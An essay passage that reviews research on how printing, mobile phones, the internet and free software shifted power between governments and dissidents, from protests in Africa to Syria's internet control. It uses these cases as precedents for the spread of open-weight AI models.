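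Governments also became large users of print. The earliest products of the Mainz presses included indulgences with a blank space for the buyer's name, which were some of Europe's first printed forms. States later used printed forms, tax schedules and regulations to give thousands of distant officials the same instructions. Dissidents could print pamphlets just as cheaply, but they couldn't use print this way because they had no officials to instruct.

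### Mobile phones and protest in Africa

Mobile phones spread much faster than printing presses and left better records. In *Liberation Technology*, published by Microeconomic Insights, Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei summarise their study of protests across Africa from 1998 to 2012, when many people were getting their first telephone of any kind. Most of these phones could call and text but not use the internet.

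Phone companies did not choose where to build at random, so Manacorda and Tesei used differences in lightning to estimate how phones affected protests. Storms damage phone equipment, so coverage spread more slowly where lightning was frequent. Lightning was unrelated to protests before phones arrived, which supports the idea that any later link came through the phones.

Phones increased protest only when the economy was doing badly. When economic growth fell by about 4 percentage points, protests per person rose by 8 to 23 per cent more in areas with full phone coverage than in areas with none. The effect was stronger in non-democracies and where the state controlled the traditional media. About half of the effect came from better information and half from easier coordination.

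Opposition movements thus gained first, but they needed a widely shared grievance and enough citizens with phones. The study measures protests, which can fail. Microeconomic Insights leaves open whether smartphones and social media have had the same effect as calls and texts.

### The internet in autocracies

Some autocrats expected to benefit from the internet. Rød and Weidmann (2015), in *Empowering activists or autocrats?*, found that the regimes that censored their newspapers most were more likely to introduce and expand internet access. These regimes often controlled the telephone companies that provided access, so they could block websites and see who visited them. Between 1993 and 2010, internet access had no detectable effect on whether autocracies became more democratic.

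Studies disagree more about how the internet affects protest. Kris Ruijgrok, using data on more than 130 countries from 1990 to 2013, found that autocracies had more protests as more of their people went online. Nils Weidmann and Espen Geelmuyden Rød looked at 1,564 cities in 61 countries from 2005 to 2012 and found fewer protests in autocracies where internet traffic was heavier. Ruijgrok counted internet users, while Weidmann and Rød counted internet addresses.

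Weidmann and Rød found that the internet made protests in autocracies less likely to begin but helped those that did begin to last longer and spread, according to a review of their book published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). This finding may reconcile the optimists and the pessimists. It also fits Dragu and Lupu's argument that a government gains most from technology when it can stop opponents before they organise.

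Kuznetsova and Tolbert (2023), in *Modelling temporal dynamics*, suggest that timing explains part of the disagreement. They examined 151 countries from 1990 to 2020. In non-democracies, growing internet use went along with more protests until 2010 and had no detectable effect afterwards. They think the internet at first spread faster than governments could learn to control it, and that the uprisings around 2010, including the Arab Spring, pushed governments to catch up. Russia, for example, left its domestic internet largely alone until the mass protests of 2011 and 2012, which people organised partly on Facebook.

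Two of their results fit this account less well. More mobile phone subscriptions were still associated with slightly more protests after 2010, and differences in measured internet censorship explained little. Kuznetsova and Tolbert suggest that governments have come to rely more on propaganda and distraction, but did not test this. The people most inclined to protest may also have been online already by 2010, in which case adding more users would have made less difference.

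### Who controlled the network in Syria

When Syria's uprising began in 2011, nearly all internet connections ran through one state-owned company, and the government could decide region by region whether people had access. *Repression Technology* (Gohdes 2020) studies how this control affected the government's violence during the civil war that followed.

Internet access let the government monitor what people wrote and find particular opponents. Cutting it off made it harder for the opposition to organise, but the government knew less about whom to target, and more of its violence was indiscriminate. In early results from Gohdes (2014), about one killing in four was targeted where the internet was fully accessible, compared with fewer than one in ten where there was no access. These figures show that the government could use the network differently in different places, but they do not isolate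 the effect of the internet, because the government chose where to allow access and where to attack.

Online surveillance made the most difference in areas that the government did not fully control. In a 2024 CPH Tech Policy Brief, Gohdes explains that it let the regime bypass the slow work of recruiting trustworthy local informants, and that it mattered less where the regime already had people. Years before language models could read the messages, the internet therefore replaced some of the human help the regime would otherwise have needed.

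Other governments have also shut down the Internet. *In dozens of countries, governments rely on Internet shutdowns to hide repression* (Dyer, Banerji and Gohdes, 2020) cites a count of 213 shutdowns in 33 countries in 2019. During a shutdown in Iran that November, security forces shot protesters while witnesses could not send videos abroad. Amnesty International took six months to identify details of more than 304 people killed.

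A model on a home computer has an advantage over a hosted one because it keeps working during an internet shutdown. Its owner can still get medical advice or translate a document, but cannot use it to tell anyone where to meet. A regime that controls the network can still fall. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, when many of its soldiers abandoned their posts as rebels advanced.

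### Free code and large platforms

Open-source software is the closest precedent for open weights, because anyone can copy it for free. In 1991 Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, published the core of what became the Linux operating system. Together with other free programs, it let anyone with a cheap computer run a website without paying a software company such as Microsoft.

Newcomers were the first to gain from free software. Google ran its early search engine on large numbers of inexpensive PCs with Linux, a free operating system, and Mark Zuckerberg built the first version of Facebook in 2004 with free software. In 2012 the French government told its ministries to consider free software when they bought computer systems. Frank Nagle of Harvard Business School compared France with other European countries and estimated that the policy increased the number of new IT companies by 9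 to 18 per cent a year.

The largest companies benefited later, and gained far more. Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google now rent out vast numbers of Linux machines. Owning the data centres let them profit from an operating system they did not own. Amazon also sold access to Elasticsearch, a free search program developed by a much smaller company, Elastic. When Elastic changed its licence in 2021 to prevent this, Amazon developed its own version from the last free one. The right to copy code, which protects small users from their suppliers, can therefore also protect a very large company from a small supplier.

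With phones, access to customers mattered most. Google gives away Android's basic code but licenses its app store and its own apps separately. Phone makers that wanted the store had to accept Google's conditions, and in 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.3 billion over some of them. In 2019, American sanctions cut the Chinese company Huawei off from Google's apps. Huawei could still use the free code, but its phone sales outside China collapsed because customers wanted the apps. It survived partly because it had a huge market at home, where people did not use Google's store.

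Both dissidents and the governments that pursue them have used free code. Tor, a free program that hides which websites a person visits, helps people get round censorship. North Korea built its operating system, Red Star, from Linux and added a function that secretly marks files so that officials can trace who has passed them on. The code in both cases was open to everyone, but only the North Korean state could decide what its citizens' computers had to run.

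Linux spread the ability to build software widely, but companies with data centres and customers gained control of the most used services. Widder and colleagues expect much the same of open AI models. Linux was the more favourable case for spreading power, because it ran well on an ordinary PC and volunteers could improve it at home.

### What is different about a model

The design of the wooden hand press changed little between Gutenberg's time and about 1800, so a dissident with a twenty-year-old press could print roughly as well as the king's printer. A year-old open model is far behind the newest models, so having open weights does not keep people equally equipped the way owning a press did.

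A phone becomes more useful for protest as more people have one, while a model can help someone with a tax appeal even if they know nobody else who has a copy. Models therefore help isolated people more than earlier technologies did, but wide access to models does not by itself connect these people to one another.

The older technologies also mainly carried messages, and people had to do the rest of the work. A tenant could learn from a pamphlet that the rent was illegal, but a model can also check the lease and write the complaint. Weak groups may therefore gain more from AI than they did from printing, but so may governments, which no longer need huge numbers of people to read the messages they collect.

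Earlier technologies are least reliable as precedents for how AI will affect people's obedience to rulers. Luther's pamphlets mattered largely because they convinced priests who already had a pulpit and councillors who already governed a city. Text messages during a protest can reach a soldier's brother, who may persuade the soldier not to shoot. In both cases, the messages could lead people the rulers depended on to change sides, but such defections matter less if AI does part of those people's work.
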